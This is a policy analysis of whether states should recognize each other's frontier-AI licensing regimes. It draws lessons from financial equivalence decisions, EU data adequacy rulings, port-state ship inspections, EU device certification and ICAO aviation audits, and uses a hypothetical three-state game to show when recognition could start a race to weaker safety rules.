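The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, uses a method called substituted compliance. A foreign firm must still register with the CFTC, but it may satisfy particular American rules by obeying comparable rules at home. On 20 December 2013, the CFTC (2013) approved this for dealers in swaps (a common kind of derivative) from Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland.

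The CFTC compared the regimes requirement by requirement. For all six jurisdictions, it accepted a broad range of rules about how a dealer runs its business, such as how it manages risk. It accepted a limited number of rules that apply to individual trades, and only for the EU and Japan. The CFTC's *Comparability Determination for the European Union* (2013) explained that comparable rules need not be identical. The CFTC would consider the aims and scope of the foreign rule, how thoroughly the foreign regulator checked compliance, and whether that regulator had the authority to enforce the rule.

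The CFTC also kept the right to examine and punish foreign dealers. It insisted on direct access to their records, even when they had disclosed them to their home regulator. This approach protects a host state far more than recognizing whole regimes does in the Kestrel example. Under it, Belmar might accept Arden's inspection of how Kestrel guards its model weights, but apply its own cyber test and reserve the right to see all of Kestrel's test records.

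This selective approach still requires the host state to take some things on trust. Parts of the EU's rules took effect only when each member state wrote them into national law. The CFTC relied on the EU's assurance that these countries had done so without material changes, and warned that its findings would be invalid if the assurance was wrong.

The process was also rushed. The approvals came one day before a temporary exemption for foreign dealers expired, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CFTC Issues Cross-Border Substituted Compliance Determinations* (2014). Commissioner Scott O'Malia dissented, objecting that the CFTC had not finished its cooperation agreements with foreign regulators, so it was unclear how they would settle disputes over matters such as access to records. He also complained that the CFTC had given no answer on the EU's trade-reporting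 rules, which were due to take effect within two months. He thought the determinations had done little to spare firms from having to comply with two sets of rules.

### The dispute over clearing houses

The 2016 decision on American clearing houses ended a long argument about how far each side should defer to the other. European clearing houses that wanted American business had to register with the CFTC and follow its rules. Global Custodian (2014) reported that Patrick Pearson, a senior Commission official, thought this arrangement could not last, because the CFTC would soon have many more foreign clearing houses to supervise and might lack the staff or money. American regulators replied that the system had worked well for 20 years.

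The EU could put pressure on the United States by withholding equivalence, but this would have hurt European banks, which under EU law would have had to hold more capital against their business with clearing houses that the EU had not recognized. The higher capital requirements were due to take effect in June 2014, but by the end of 2015 the European Commission had postponed them four times, by six months each time. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/2326* (2015), which contains the fourth postponement, explains that banks might otherwise pull out of foreign clearing houses and disrupt the markets there. Belmar would face the same difficulty if its hospitals and companies already depended on Kestrel's models when it judged Arden's regime.

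The two sides announced a settlement on 10 February 2016, after what the EU's financial services commissioner called "more than three years of discussion". Under the CFTC and European Commission's *Common approach for transatlantic CCPs* (2016), the EU would recognize the American regime on the conditions described above, with an exemption for American farm contracts that posed little risk to Europe. CFTC staff would propose accepting most of the EU's requirements as comparable and simplify registration for European clearing houses. The deal covered only clearing houses under the CFTC. Those under the other American market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, had to wait for a separate decision, which the European Commission (2021) described as a first step towards recognizing them.

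Both regimes followed the same international principles, and their remaining differences were narrow enough to express in days of margin. Even under these unusually favourable conditions, the negotiators needed more than three years. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time.

### Switzerland loses recognition for its stock exchanges

In 2017 the EU recognized Swiss stock exchanges as equivalent, but only for one year. Bruegel's *The consequences of Switzerland’s lost equivalence status* (2019) describes how the Commission tied any extension to progress on a general agreement about the roughly 120 treaties between Switzerland and the EU. The Commission extended recognition once, to the end of June 2019, and let it lapse when the Swiss government had still not signed the agreement.

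Investment firms in the EU could no longer trade Swiss shares on Swiss exchanges if those shares also traded in the EU. Switzerland had prepared for this and, from 1 July 2019, banned trading venues in the EU from offering certain Swiss shares, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *FDF activates protective measure to protect stock exchange infrastructure* (2019). Because those shares then no longer traded in the EU, the restriction did not apply to them, and European firms could keep trading them in Zurich. Before the ban, about a third of trading in Swiss companies took place in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Why Swiss Spat With EU Is Spilling Into Stock Markets*. Several venues in London, which was still in the EU, stopped trading Swiss shares.

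So the lapse did little harm to the Swiss exchanges and some harm to the EU's own venues. The Swiss State Secretariat for International Finance's *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (2025) confirms that the EU had not restored recognition by April 2025, and that Switzerland had moved its countermeasure into ordinary law. Britain recognized the Swiss rules in February 2021, soon after it left the EU's single market.

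The dispute over Swiss exchanges did not concern their safety or the quality of their supervision. A state that unilaterally recognizes foreign AI licences could similarly withdraw recognition to put pressure on a developer's home state during a disagreement over tariffs or fishing. Developers would have to plan for losing access for reasons unrelated to their models. The public would also learn less from a withdrawal, because they could not tell whether it was a safety warning or a bargaining move.

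### Icesave and the limits of home-country supervision

The EU goes beyond equivalence for banks within its single market, which Iceland and Norway have also joined. Under an arrangement called passporting, a bank licensed in one member country may open branches in the others, and its home supervisor remains chiefly responsible for its soundness.

Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, used its passport to take savings online under the name Icesave, in Britain from 2006 and in the Netherlands from 2008. Its high interest rates attracted some 400,000 savers in the two countries. Because the accounts belonged to branches of Landsbanki, Icelandic authorities supervised the bank's solvency and an Icelandic fund guaranteed the first €20,000 or so of each deposit. The British and Dutch authorities had only limited powers over the branches.

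Iceland's three big banks had by then grown to around ten times the country's annual output. All three collapsed in October 2008, and the guarantee fund had far too little money to pay the foreign depositors. Britain used an anti-terrorism law to freeze Landsbanki's British assets. The British and Dutch governments compensated most savers themselves and asked Iceland to repay them, but Icelandic voters rejected the terms in referendums in 2010 and 2011. In January 2013 the EFTA Court, which rules on single-market law for Iceland, held that Iceland had not broken the deposit-guarantee rules. The two governments recovered their money from the sale of Landsbanki's assets, which took until 2016.

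Iceland had adopted much the same banking rules as Britain and the Netherlands, so lax rules alone cannot explain why its banks failed. It had too few supervisors for banks of that size and could not afford to cover the losses. Britain and the Netherlands had nevertheless let their own citizens depend on Iceland's supervision and its ability to cover losses.

Spillover harm from a frontier model could be harder to repair than harm from a failed bank. Landsbanki had assets that administrators could sell, and its savers had lost money, which can be repaid. If criminals used Kestrel's model to shut down Belmar's hospitals, the damage might exceed what Kestrel's assets or Arden's budget could cover, and no payment could reverse any patients' deaths.

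### The agreement between Britain and Switzerland

Britain and Switzerland have since tried a more cautious form of recognition in finance. They signed the Berne Financial Services Agreement in December 2023, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers insurance, asset management and several other kinds of business, according to the Swiss Bankers Association's *BFSA* (2025). Unlike most arrangements in finance, it is a reciprocal treaty, under which each country accepts that the other's rules and supervision meet a similarly high standard.

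The UK-Swiss agreement covers only wholesale and sophisticated clients. A firm also needs authorization at home for the services it wants to offer abroad and a place on an official register, according to the British conduct regulator's guide, the FCA's *Berne Financial Services Agreement for UK and Swiss firms*. Swiss investment firms can then serve professional and very wealthy British clients without a British licence, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Implementation of the Berne Financial Services Agreement*. British regulators can still use some supervisory and enforcement tools against these firms.

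The arrangement for investment services therefore does not cover ordinary savers like those who lost access to their money in 2008. A similar arrangement for AI might let Kestrel sell to vetted companies in Belmar on Arden's licence alone but require Belmar's approval before a public release. This would help with harms to Kestrel's own customers but much less with misuse, because an attacker could steal a vetted company's login, and the victims might never have dealt with Kestrel. The Berne agreement has not yet been through a financial crisis or the failure of a major firm that relied on it.

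### Data protection, where courts review the decision

EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries outside the single market. The Commission can lift most of these restrictions for a country by finding that it protects data adequately, which lets companies send data there without further safeguards. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains that the country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. This finding, called an adequacy decision, is in effect an equivalence determination. But individuals have been far more successful at challenging adequacy decisions in court than other equivalence determinations, because privacy and data protection are fundamental rights in the EU.

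Legal challenges by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems led the European Court of Justice to annul two such decisions for the United States. In October 2015 the court annulled the first, Safe Harbour, which had been in place since 2000. It held that adequate protection had to be essentially equivalent to the EU's, though the foreign country could achieve it by different means. The Commission adopted a replacement, the Privacy Shield, in 2016, and the court annulled that in July 2020. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), American surveillance practices fell short of EU standards for privacy and redress in both cases. In the second judgment the court objected that surveillance was not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no independent tribunal to complain to.

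The United States then restricted its surveillance by executive order and created a court to review complaints. In 2023 the Commission adopted a third decision, the Data Privacy Framework. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, notes that Latombe sits on the board of France's data-protection authority but sued in a personal capacity. The court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It found the new review court independent enough and ruled that American agencies could collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval, provided that a court could review the collection afterwards.

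The judges assessed American law as it stood in 2023, so their ruling gave little reassurance about later changes in Washington. Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, asking the court to set aside the judgment and annul the framework (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, called the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington.

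Courts have been a check on the Commission, which had strong commercial reasons to keep data flowing and twice accepted protection that judges later found inadequate. But the check was slow. Safe Harbour stood for 15 years before it was struck down, and the companies that relied on it then immediately lost their legal basis for transferring data. Citizens of Belmar might well want a similar right to challenge a finding that Arden's AI regime was equivalent, but a judgment that arrived years after a dangerous model's release would come too late.

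In both annulments, the court objected mainly to the powers of American intelligence agencies, which fall largely outside ordinary privacy law. A similar problem could arise with AI, because governments also treat frontier models as a matter of national security, and some of the most important tests may be secret. A host state could be satisfied with the home state's published safety rules and still have no way to know what the home state's security agencies had ordered a developer to do or withhold.

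### Are similar rules and strong institutions enough?

Financial regulators have long cooperated through informal networks and non-binding standards, since no international organization governs the field. In *Mutual Recognition in International Finance*, Verdier (2011) describes two models for going further and accepting each other's supervision. In Europe, states delegated substantial power to supranational institutions, linked recognition to cooperation on other issues, and kept political checks on the delegated power. The other model is a deal between two states, such as the one American and Australian securities regulators made in 2008. Verdier argues that recognition creates cooperation problems that someone must be able to manage, so he expects it to work only among states with similar rules and strong institutions.

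According to Gadinis (2011) in *A Response to Pierre-Hugues Verdier*, the underlying question is how regulators can admit institutions shaped by another state's regime without imposing their own requirements. The American data cases fit Verdier's conditions well, because recognition kept failing where the two sides' surveillance rules differed. Icesave supports the condition about institutions in particular. Iceland shared Europe's rules and was subject to a supranational court, but neither could make up for a weak domestic supervisor. The court could only decide afterwards whether Iceland had broken the law.

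Switzerland had capable regulators and rules that the EU had already accepted, but it still lost recognition because recognition was linked to other issues. Inside the EU, such links help to sustain recognition. The EU has treated British clearing houses less severely. Although Britain inherited its rules from the EU, the EU has recognized its clearing houses only for limited periods, most recently until June 2028. EU Reporter's *Commission extends time-limited equivalence for UK central counterparties* explains that the EU wants the time to reduce its dependence on them. Similar rules and strong institutions therefore seem necessary but not sufficient for deep recognition. The host state must also be comfortable relying on the home state and must not want to use recognition as leverage.

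For shallower arrangements, even Verdier's conditions look too strict. The EU treats bank supervision in 26 very different jurisdictions as equivalent to its own, relying largely on their own accounts of it, because it gives up little by doing so. Licensing states could probably recognize each other's record-keeping rules just as easily. Recognizing another state's approval of a model with dangerous capabilities would require stricter conditions, because the host state has a great deal to lose.

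Financial regulators can also judge foreign regimes against international standards. Most countries on the EU's banking list follow at least part of the Basel standards, a detailed international rulebook for banks. The European Banking Authority also takes account of whether a country is on the grey list of the Financial Action Task Force, which audits national controls on money laundering. Licensing states have no comparable standard for frontier AI, although one proposal is to create a Technology Stability Board. Until they agree on a standard, each state will have to judge the others' regimes against its own law, and two states could reach opposite conclusions about the same regulator.

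## Does recognition reward the weakest regime?

A state that recognizes another's AI rules must also consider how that state will behave afterwards. If Belmar and Corvia accept every licence that Arden grants, Arden can loosen its rules without Kestrel losing any foreign sales, and part of the resulting harm falls abroad. Whether this would start a race to the weakest regime depends mostly on where the harm falls and on whether other states can still refuse a weak licence.

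### A game with three states

Suppose three states, Arden, Belmar and Corvia, each have one frontier developer and start with equally strict rules. Each government may switch to a weak rule, for example by dropping a cyber test. Each switch saves that state's developer 10, which could stand for billions of dollars, and causes expected harm of 24, split equally so that each state bears 8.

Under unconditional recognition, a government that weakens its rule gains 10 and bears 8 of the extra harm, so weakening leaves it 2 better off whatever the other two governments do. But if all three weaken their rules, each gains 10, bears 24 of the harm and ends up 14 worse off.

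| States that weaken | Result for each weak state | Result for each strict state | All three together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| One | +2 | −8 | −14 |
| Two | −6 | −16 | −28 |
| Three | −14 | – | −42 |

Staying strict does not protect a state from its neighbours' weaker rules. If Arden and Belmar have both weakened their rules, Corvia scores minus 16 by staying strict and minus 14 by weakening its own.

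If host states refuse weak licences, Kestrel loses sales worth 6, half of them in each host state. Weakening its rule would then leave Arden at minus 4 (10 minus 8 minus 6), so Arden keeps the strict rule. Under unconditional recognition, Kestrel keeps those sales, and Arden again has an incentive to weaken its rule because doing so yields a net gain of 2.

If all the harm stayed in Arden, weakening its regime would bring it a gain of 10 and harm of 24, a net loss of 14, so Arden would never do it. Recognition would then be safe even without a penalty.

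### Changing the assumptions

In the game, governments know how much harm a weak rule causes, care only about their own citizens and developers, and choose once. Users gain nothing from weaker rules. The game's results depend heavily on some of these assumptions.

Whether a government gains by weakening its regime under recognition depends mostly on where the harm falls. If weakening saves 10 and causes harm of 24, the government gains as long as less than about 42% of the harm stays at home. Adding members to the arrangement lowers the share that stays at home. With two states, each bears 12 of the harm, so a government that weakens its regime loses 2. With ten, each bears only 2.4, and the government gains 7.6. In both cases, if every member weakens its regime, each ends at minus 14.

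The damaging race happens only when the harm from a weak rule is between 10 and 30. If the harm were less than 10, all three states would be better off with weak rules. If it were more than 30, no government would weaken its rule, because its own share of the harm would exceed its developer's saving. But governments have to estimate the harm, and for frontier models they have little evidence. A government that estimates the harm at 24 when it is really 60 will weaken its rule and lose 10 by doing so.

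Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, so Belmar could withdraw recognition if Arden weakened its rule. That threat might keep Arden strict, provided that Belmar would notice the change and act quickly. But governments can be slow to act, as when the EU delayed six years before withdrawing recognition from some foreign credit-rating regimes.

Refusal deters less as more governments weaken their rules, because a government that has weakened its rule for its own developer can hardly turn away a foreign model that meets the same weak rule. If Belmar has already weakened its rule, Arden would lose sales only in Corvia by doing the same, and its payoff from weakening would be minus 1. If Corvia has weakened too, Arden would lose no sales and gain 2. In this version of the game, it therefore takes two lax governments to start a race.

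### What economic models predict

Grossman, McCalman and Staiger (2021), in *The "New" Economics of Trade Agreements*, showed when mutual recognition can replace detailed negotiation over rules. In their model, firms in two countries design products for local tastes, and making very different versions for the two markets costs more. If a product affects only its buyer, the most profitable designs are also the best for the world. Without an agreement, governments distort these designs by setting standards that handicap foreign firms, hoping to move production home.

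Recognition stops them, because an exporter can always follow its own government's standard instead. Recognition gives the best possible outcome if each government may set at least two standards, so that its firms can sell one version at home and another abroad. This is a strong argument for recognition, but it applies to products whose risks fall on the people who choose them.

The result fails when one person's purchase affects other people, as an unsafe car does. Buyers ignore the harm to others, so the most profitable design is no longer the best one. Each government then gains by setting an export standard a little closer to what its firms want, because the harm falls on the public abroad. Grossman and colleagues show that this happens even if the harm stays in the country where people use the product. They left cross-border harm out of their analysis because it so obviously calls for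 international cooperation. An AI model that helps criminals in one country attack hospitals in another causes the kind of harm they left out.

One proposal is to negotiate standards directly where the harms are severe and rely on recognition elsewhere, unless a host state can prove harm.

*A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards* (Costinot, 2008) compares recognition with national treatment, the WTO principle that a government may set rules for its own market but must treat imports no worse than domestic goods. In the model, each of two countries has one firm, which can sell a dirty version of a product or a clean version that costs more to make. The dirty version harms people in the country where consumers use it. Under national treatment, governments require the clean version too readily because they ignore the foreign firm's profits. Under recognition,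 they don't require it readily enough because they ignore the harm their own firm's product causes abroad.

Suppose, for example, that no buyer would pay more than 100 for the product, the dirty version costs nothing to make and the clean version costs 15. Costinot's equations then imply that the two countries should require the clean version once each dirty unit does 18.5 of harm. They would require it at about 14 under national treatment, but only at 42.5 under recognition. For nearly all harm levels between 18.5 and 42.5, recognition also leaves them worse off than no agreement, because without one each government would at least hold imports to the clean standard.

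Costinot calls the outcome under recognition a race to the bottom, although no firm has to relocate for it to happen. Governments loosen their rules to help their own firms export. When the harm is very small or very large, national treatment and recognition lead to the same rules, much as the race in the three-state game disappears at both extremes.

Governments have another reason to be lax when buyers cannot judge quality. In *The Selection Principle and Market Failure in Systems Competition*, Sinn (1997) argued that governments tend to take on tasks that markets have failed at, so competition between governments is likely to fail in the same way. For quality standards, this may lead to a "competition of laxity".

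Sinn (2001), in *The New Systems Competition*, applied the argument to banks. If savers can't judge a bank's risks or the rules that govern it, a regulator can let its banks take bigger risks at the savers' expense. The regulator's own country gains more when more of those savers are foreigners. A hospital in Belmar would be in much the same position as these savers, since it could hardly tell how thoroughly Arden had tested Kestrel's model.

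Spencer (2003), in *Can National Banking Systems Compete*, found Sinn's basic argument about bank regulators unpersuasive. *Jurisdictional Competition For Quality Standards*, a reply to Sinn, shows that the worst result depends on there being many small jurisdictions. With a few large ones, standards end up above the minimum, though still below the efficient level. If governments do not subsidize producers that work under strict rules, standards generally converge on those of the jurisdiction that values quality least, and go no lower. If buyers can judge governments' standards better than they can judge products, competition may work better than a single standard.

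Only a few states are likely to license frontier models, so the reply probably describes them better than Sinn's original model does. But the least cautious of those states would still set the level of safety for all of them. Better-informed buyers would do little to prevent misuse, since the victims may never have bought the AI model.

### Ships that choose their flag

Shipping has tested these ideas for decades. A merchant ship operates mainly under the law of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can choose that country. Open registries, whose flags critics call flags of convenience, accept foreign-owned ships with few conditions. The ten largest hold 55% of the world's merchant tonnage, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. Lower costs are part of the attraction, but tests by the economist Vuillemey indicate that escaping responsibility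 is a dominant motive. Shipowners have also put each vessel into its own subsidiary, which limits what accident victims can recover.

European governments responded with the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), under which inspectors board foreign ships in port and check them against international conventions. They can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it and ban repeat offenders from the region's ports. Since 1999 the Paris MoU has also ranked flags on White, Grey and Black Lists, based on their ships' detentions over three years. Ships from well-run registries face fewer inspections, so owners who use a careless registry lose time and money.

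The table compares six flags, using figures from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 1999* and the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026).

| Flag | Inspections ending in detention, 1997–1999 | Inspections ending in detention, 2023–2025 | Change of list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turkey | 21.9% | 3.8% | Black to White |
| Malta | 11.1% | 2.8% | Black to White |
| Cyprus | 10.8% | 3.0% | Black to White |
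| Panama | 10.4% | 5.9% | Black to White |
| Liberia | 4.9% | 4.4% | White both times |
| Marshall Islands | 2.8% | 3.2% | White both times |

The Black List shrank from 29 flags to 10 between the two periods. Across all flags, inspectors detained ships in 11.21% of inspections in 1995, 9.15% in 1999 and 2.99% in 2019. The rate then rose gradually to 4.18% in 2025, and the Paris MoU has found no single cause for the increase.

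These figures are encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of the inspections. Detention rates depend partly on which ships inspectors choose to check. The rate rose from 3.65% in 1991 to about three times that four years later, and it is hard to believe that ships became three times as dangerous in that time. Malta and Cyprus also joined the EU in 2004, which gave them other reasons to improve. Liberia and the Marshall Islands were already doing fairly well in 1999, so open registries are not always lax.

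The body that coordinates ship inspections in the Asia-Pacific region carried out 35,546 in 2025 and regards a falling casualty rate as proof that they work, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. But the rate could also have fallen because ships improved for other reasons.

DeSombre (2006) concludes in *Flagging Standards* that excluding low-standard ships turned a race to the bottom into a race to the middle. Open registries came under pressure to raise their standards, while traditional maritime states lowered theirs somewhat by creating second registries with looser rules.

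The pressure works because shipowners need the ports. After Montenegro joined the Paris MoU in 2023, ships with cargo for mainland Europe had virtually no alternative to ports where Paris MoU inspectors could board them, according to gCaptain's *Paris MoU Detention Rates Remain Above Pre-Pandemic Levels*. The inspectors also apply the same international conventions everywhere, so shipping combines common rules with checks by the host state. The ports would not have had this leverage if they had promised to accept every flag state's certificate without inspection.

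Ships that never call at these ports largely escape the system, though they can still pollute the coasts they pass. The Paris MoU's latest report warns of substandard vessels passing through its members' coastal waters without stopping. Some belong to the "shadow fleet" that carries sanctioned oil. Gabon's registry, which Russia's shadow fleet uses, had too few European inspections to receive a ranking for 2023, according to The Maritime Executive's *Paris MoU Safety Detentions Remain High Compared to Pre-Pandemic Era*. TradeWinds reports that the registries of Gabon, Eswatini and Guinea-Bissau have expanded dramatically.

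### Certifiers and the PIP breast implants

Standards can also slip when governments share the same rules but rely on private certifiers to apply them. Many flag states leave ship surveys to classification societies, which shipowners pay. In 1999 the Paris MoU held these societies responsible for at least one serious defect in 24% of detentions. Similarly, a manufacturer of higher-risk medical devices chooses and pays an approved certifier in any EU member state, whose approval lets it sell them throughout the EU.

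The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under this system, with a certificate from the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled most of them with a cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Its staff knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. The auditors examined the company's quality system and paperwork but did not test the implants. By the time the French regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, about 300,000 women worldwide, possibly more, had received PIP implants. A French court later sent the company's founder to prison.

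In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on evidence of a problem. By then the EU had begun to require unannounced audits, and it replaced its device law the same year.

The PIP case is poor evidence that governments compete to weaken their laws, because the EU's requirements were the same in every member state and PIP deliberately broke them. There is better evidence that manufacturers could shop around for a lenient certifier. In 2012 the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* reported that undercover journalists had found European certifiers ready to approve a fictitious hip implant modelled on one that had already failed in patients.

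In the three-state game, Arden gains just as much if it signs a common standard and then lets its inspectors apply it leniently to Kestrel. Other states would also find lenient inspection harder to detect than a change in the law.

### When trade raises standards

Trade can push standards up as well as down. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how California's strict limits on car exhaust spread elsewhere. American law let California set tougher limits than the national ones, and carmakers that wanted to sell there had to meet them. In 1990 Congress brought the national limits up to California's and allowed the state to go further. German carmakers, who already built cleaner cars for the American market, supported stricter limits in Europe, where their French and Italian competitors were less prepared to meet them.

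Vogel's cases depended on a large, rich market with strict rules and on producers who stood to gain when those rules spread. They also depended on a government that could refuse products that broke the rules. If California had had to admit any car that was legal in Ohio, manufacturers would have had much less reason to build cleaner cars.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version of this the Brussels effect. In her account, companies follow EU rules worldwide when they cannot afford to leave the EU market and when making one product for everyone is cheaper than making several. The rules must also be strict, and the EU must be able to enforce them. It helps if the rules protect consumers, because consumers stay in the EU and a company cannot avoid the rules by moving its headquarters.

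AI shows signs of this effect. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports that nearly half the companies that cite the EU's AI Act in their governance disclosures have no legal duty to follow it. This is stronger evidence about what companies write in their disclosures than about how they build or test their models.

For frontier models, the effect probably depends on the type of rule. Training a model is so expensive that Kestrel would be unlikely to train a separate one for Belmar, and the results of a cyber test apply to every copy of a model. If Belmar required the test before release, users in Arden and Corvia would benefit too. A rule about which questions the model may answer is much easier to confine to Belmar, because Kestrel can add a filter for users there. Kestrel might also release the model in Belmar a few months late, or not at all.

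Unconditional recognition would give up most of this influence, because the tougher test would bind only Belmar's own developers, who would have good reason to lobby for its repeal. States with large markets and strict rules therefore have the most to lose from recognition, while a small state that developers could easily do without would lose much less.

### What refusing a licence cannot stop

Even a state that keeps the right to refuse a foreign licence has less power over frontier AI than a port has over a ship. Belmar can keep Kestrel's model off its market, but Kestrel can still train the model in Arden and use it there for its own research. If the model causes an accident during that work, or if thieves steal its weights, the harm can reach Belmar even though the model was never sold there. Criminals can also attack Belmar using the model from a country that allows it.

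In the three-state game, Belmar bears 8 in harm when Arden weakens its rule. Suppose that only 3 of this comes from people using the model inside Belmar, and that access to the model is worth 4 to Belmar's hospitals and companies. Once Arden has issued a weak licence, refusing the model would spare Belmar 3 in harm but deprive it of 4 in benefits. Belmar would do better to accept the model, and if Arden expects this, the threat of refusal will not deter Arden.

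Belmar could make the threat more believable by writing the refusal into law, so that its regulator had no choice. It could also refuse early, before its hospitals came to depend on the model the way European banks came to depend on foreign clearing houses.

Lost sales may also be too small to deter Arden from weakening its rule. In the original game they cost Arden 6, which was enough. If Kestrel made nearly all its money at home, a refusal might cost only 1, and weakening would leave Arden 1 ahead. Arden could also gain more from a weak rule, perhaps because Kestrel could use new models sooner in its own research or supply them to Arden's army. With a gain of 15 instead of 10, Arden would be 1 ahead even after losing 6 in sales. Foreign customers have less influence over developers as developers get more value from using their own models internally.

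Host states would have more influence if they acted together, as the European ports did. They might also control something developers need before they have anything to sell, most obviously advanced chips. One of the schemes for certifying national regimes would deny these chips to states without a certificate. That would affect training and internal use, which a ban on sales does not, but it would work only if the countries that make the chips took part.

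Some features of frontier AI make a race to the bottom less likely than in shipping. An owner can move a ship to another registry with little more than paperwork, whereas a frontier developer needs huge data centres, a lot of electricity and specialists who may not want to emigrate. Marwala nevertheless warns, in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, that developers may move their work to places with fewer restrictions. A developer can keep its headquarters where it is and build its next data centre elsewhere. The models of Costinot and of Grossman and colleagues suggest that governments may loosen rules even for developers who never threaten to leave.

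Marwala's proposal includes mutual recognition of core safety standards, backed by records that outsiders can check. Recognition that depends on a minimum standard and outside audits would let Belmar go on refusing weak licences, so Arden would still risk losing sales if it issued them. This would do little about a model that Arden let Kestrel train and use at home but never sell, unless the minimum standard also covered what developers do before release.

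## Can a minimum standard and outside audits keep recognition safe?

Civil aviation is the most complete working example of recognition above a minimum standard. Almost every country lets airlines fly in with certificates that other governments issued. Host governments accept these certificates because they share a minimum standard, outsiders audit each government's regulator, and they can still turn an aircraft away. Governments also have strong reasons to care about each other's rules, since a badly maintained aircraft can crash in a country that never certified it.

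### The Chicago Convention

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in December 1944, requires each member state to accept the others' certificates of airworthiness and crew licences (Article 33, in the text published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO 1953). This duty applies only if the rules behind these documents "are equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the convention. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 members, writes those standards.

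ICAO can raise the minimum without a new treaty. Its Council, now 36 states, adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of ICAO's member states object. An agreement on frontier AI would need a procedure at least this quick, because ratifying a treaty for each new danger would take years.

Under Article 38, a state that does not follow a standard must tell ICAO at once how its own practice differs. When ICAO amends a standard, the state has 60 days to give notice, and ICAO then informs every other member. A government can therefore depart from a standard without leaving the convention, but it may lose the benefit of recognition. Under Articles 39 and 40, if an aircraft falls short of an airworthiness standard, its certificate must list every shortfall, and it may fly abroad only with the permission of the states it enters. Arden could similarly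 declare that it runs no cyber test. Kestrel's licence would then list the missing test, and Belmar could refuse to accept the licence.

Under Article 32, a state may refuse to accept its own nationals' foreign crew licences for flights over its territory. This addresses people who go abroad for an easier licence. An AI agreement could include a similar clause, so that Corvia could refuse to accept Arden's licence for a developer that had left Corvia to avoid its security audit. Companies change nationality more easily than pilots do, so the clause would have to be based on who controls the developer and where it trains its models.

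Other parts of the convention would work badly for AI. Article 41 exempts an aircraft type from a new airworthiness standard if its maker submits the prototype within three years of the standard's adoption. Aircraft makers need that much notice, but three years would be far too long for frontier models.

Article 33 also covers only visiting aircraft. If an airline in Belmar buys an aircraft made in Arden and registers it at home, Belmar's regulator normally approves the design too, after a shorter review that relies heavily on Arden's work. A model that runs on Kestrel's servers in Arden is a little like a visiting aircraft, because Kestrel can withdraw it. Weights that a company in Belmar installs in its own data centre are more like an aircraft registered in Belmar, and Belmar would have good reason to examine them more closely.

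### Auditing the regulators

A government can copy all of ICAO's standards into its law and employ nobody to enforce them. ICAO has therefore audited governments' safety oversight since 1999, though it does not audit airlines. By January 2025, according to ICAO, it had done this work in 187 states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic.

The auditors examine eight elements of a state's system. Five concern what the state has set up, such as its aviation law, its regulator and the training of its inspectors. The other three concern whether the regulator licenses properly, keeps checking licence holders and gets problems fixed. The auditors work through a standard list of questions, and the state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which they rate it satisfactory.

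ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives an average score of 68.67% for audits from 2022 to 2024. States scored lowest on resolving safety issues (57.14%), continuing surveillance (63.07%) and qualified technical staff (63.21%). Governments evidently find it easier to pass aviation laws than to enforce them. Belmar could easily miss the same weakness in Arden if it relied on a questionnaire, as the EU's banking regulator did.

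The scoring system has an obvious flaw because it counts every question equally. Arden could score 95% while failing the one question about whether its regulator can stop a release. ICAO partly makes up for this by reporting a "significant safety concern" when a state lets a licence holder keep using the licence without meeting the minimum requirements, and this puts international aviation at immediate risk. It shares the details with all its members, which decide for themselves what to do.

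States can also delay audits. ICAO postponed ten activities at states' request between 2022 and 2024. If a state delayed an audit of its AI regulator by six months, the regulator might approve a whole generation of models in the meantime.

### How the United States and the EU use their markets

ICAO cannot ground an airline, so it relies heavily on large markets to enforce its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started examining foreign regulators in 1992 and has published ratings since 1994. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the ratings assess a country's ability to meet ICAO standards, not that of its individual airlines. Countries that meet the standards are in Category 1, and the rest are in Category 2. Mexico fell to Category 2 in May 2021. Its airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could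 not add any until the FAA restored Mexico's Category 1 rating in September 2023.

The first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the regulators examined. The FAA reported in the Federal Register (2022) that 90% of rated countries were by then in Category 1. The FAA treats this as evidence that the programme works, and it probably does, but the two figures cover different groups of countries. Since 2013 the FAA has removed inactive countries from the list. It assesses an unrated country only after one of its airlines applies to serve the United States or to carry an American airline's flight code, so a country with a weak regulator may never be assessed.

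In 2022 the FAA made two rule changes that would also suit frontier AI. One cut the time that inactive countries stay on the list from four years to two, because the FAA had found that its information became unreliable after two years without regular safety work between the FAA and the country's regulator.

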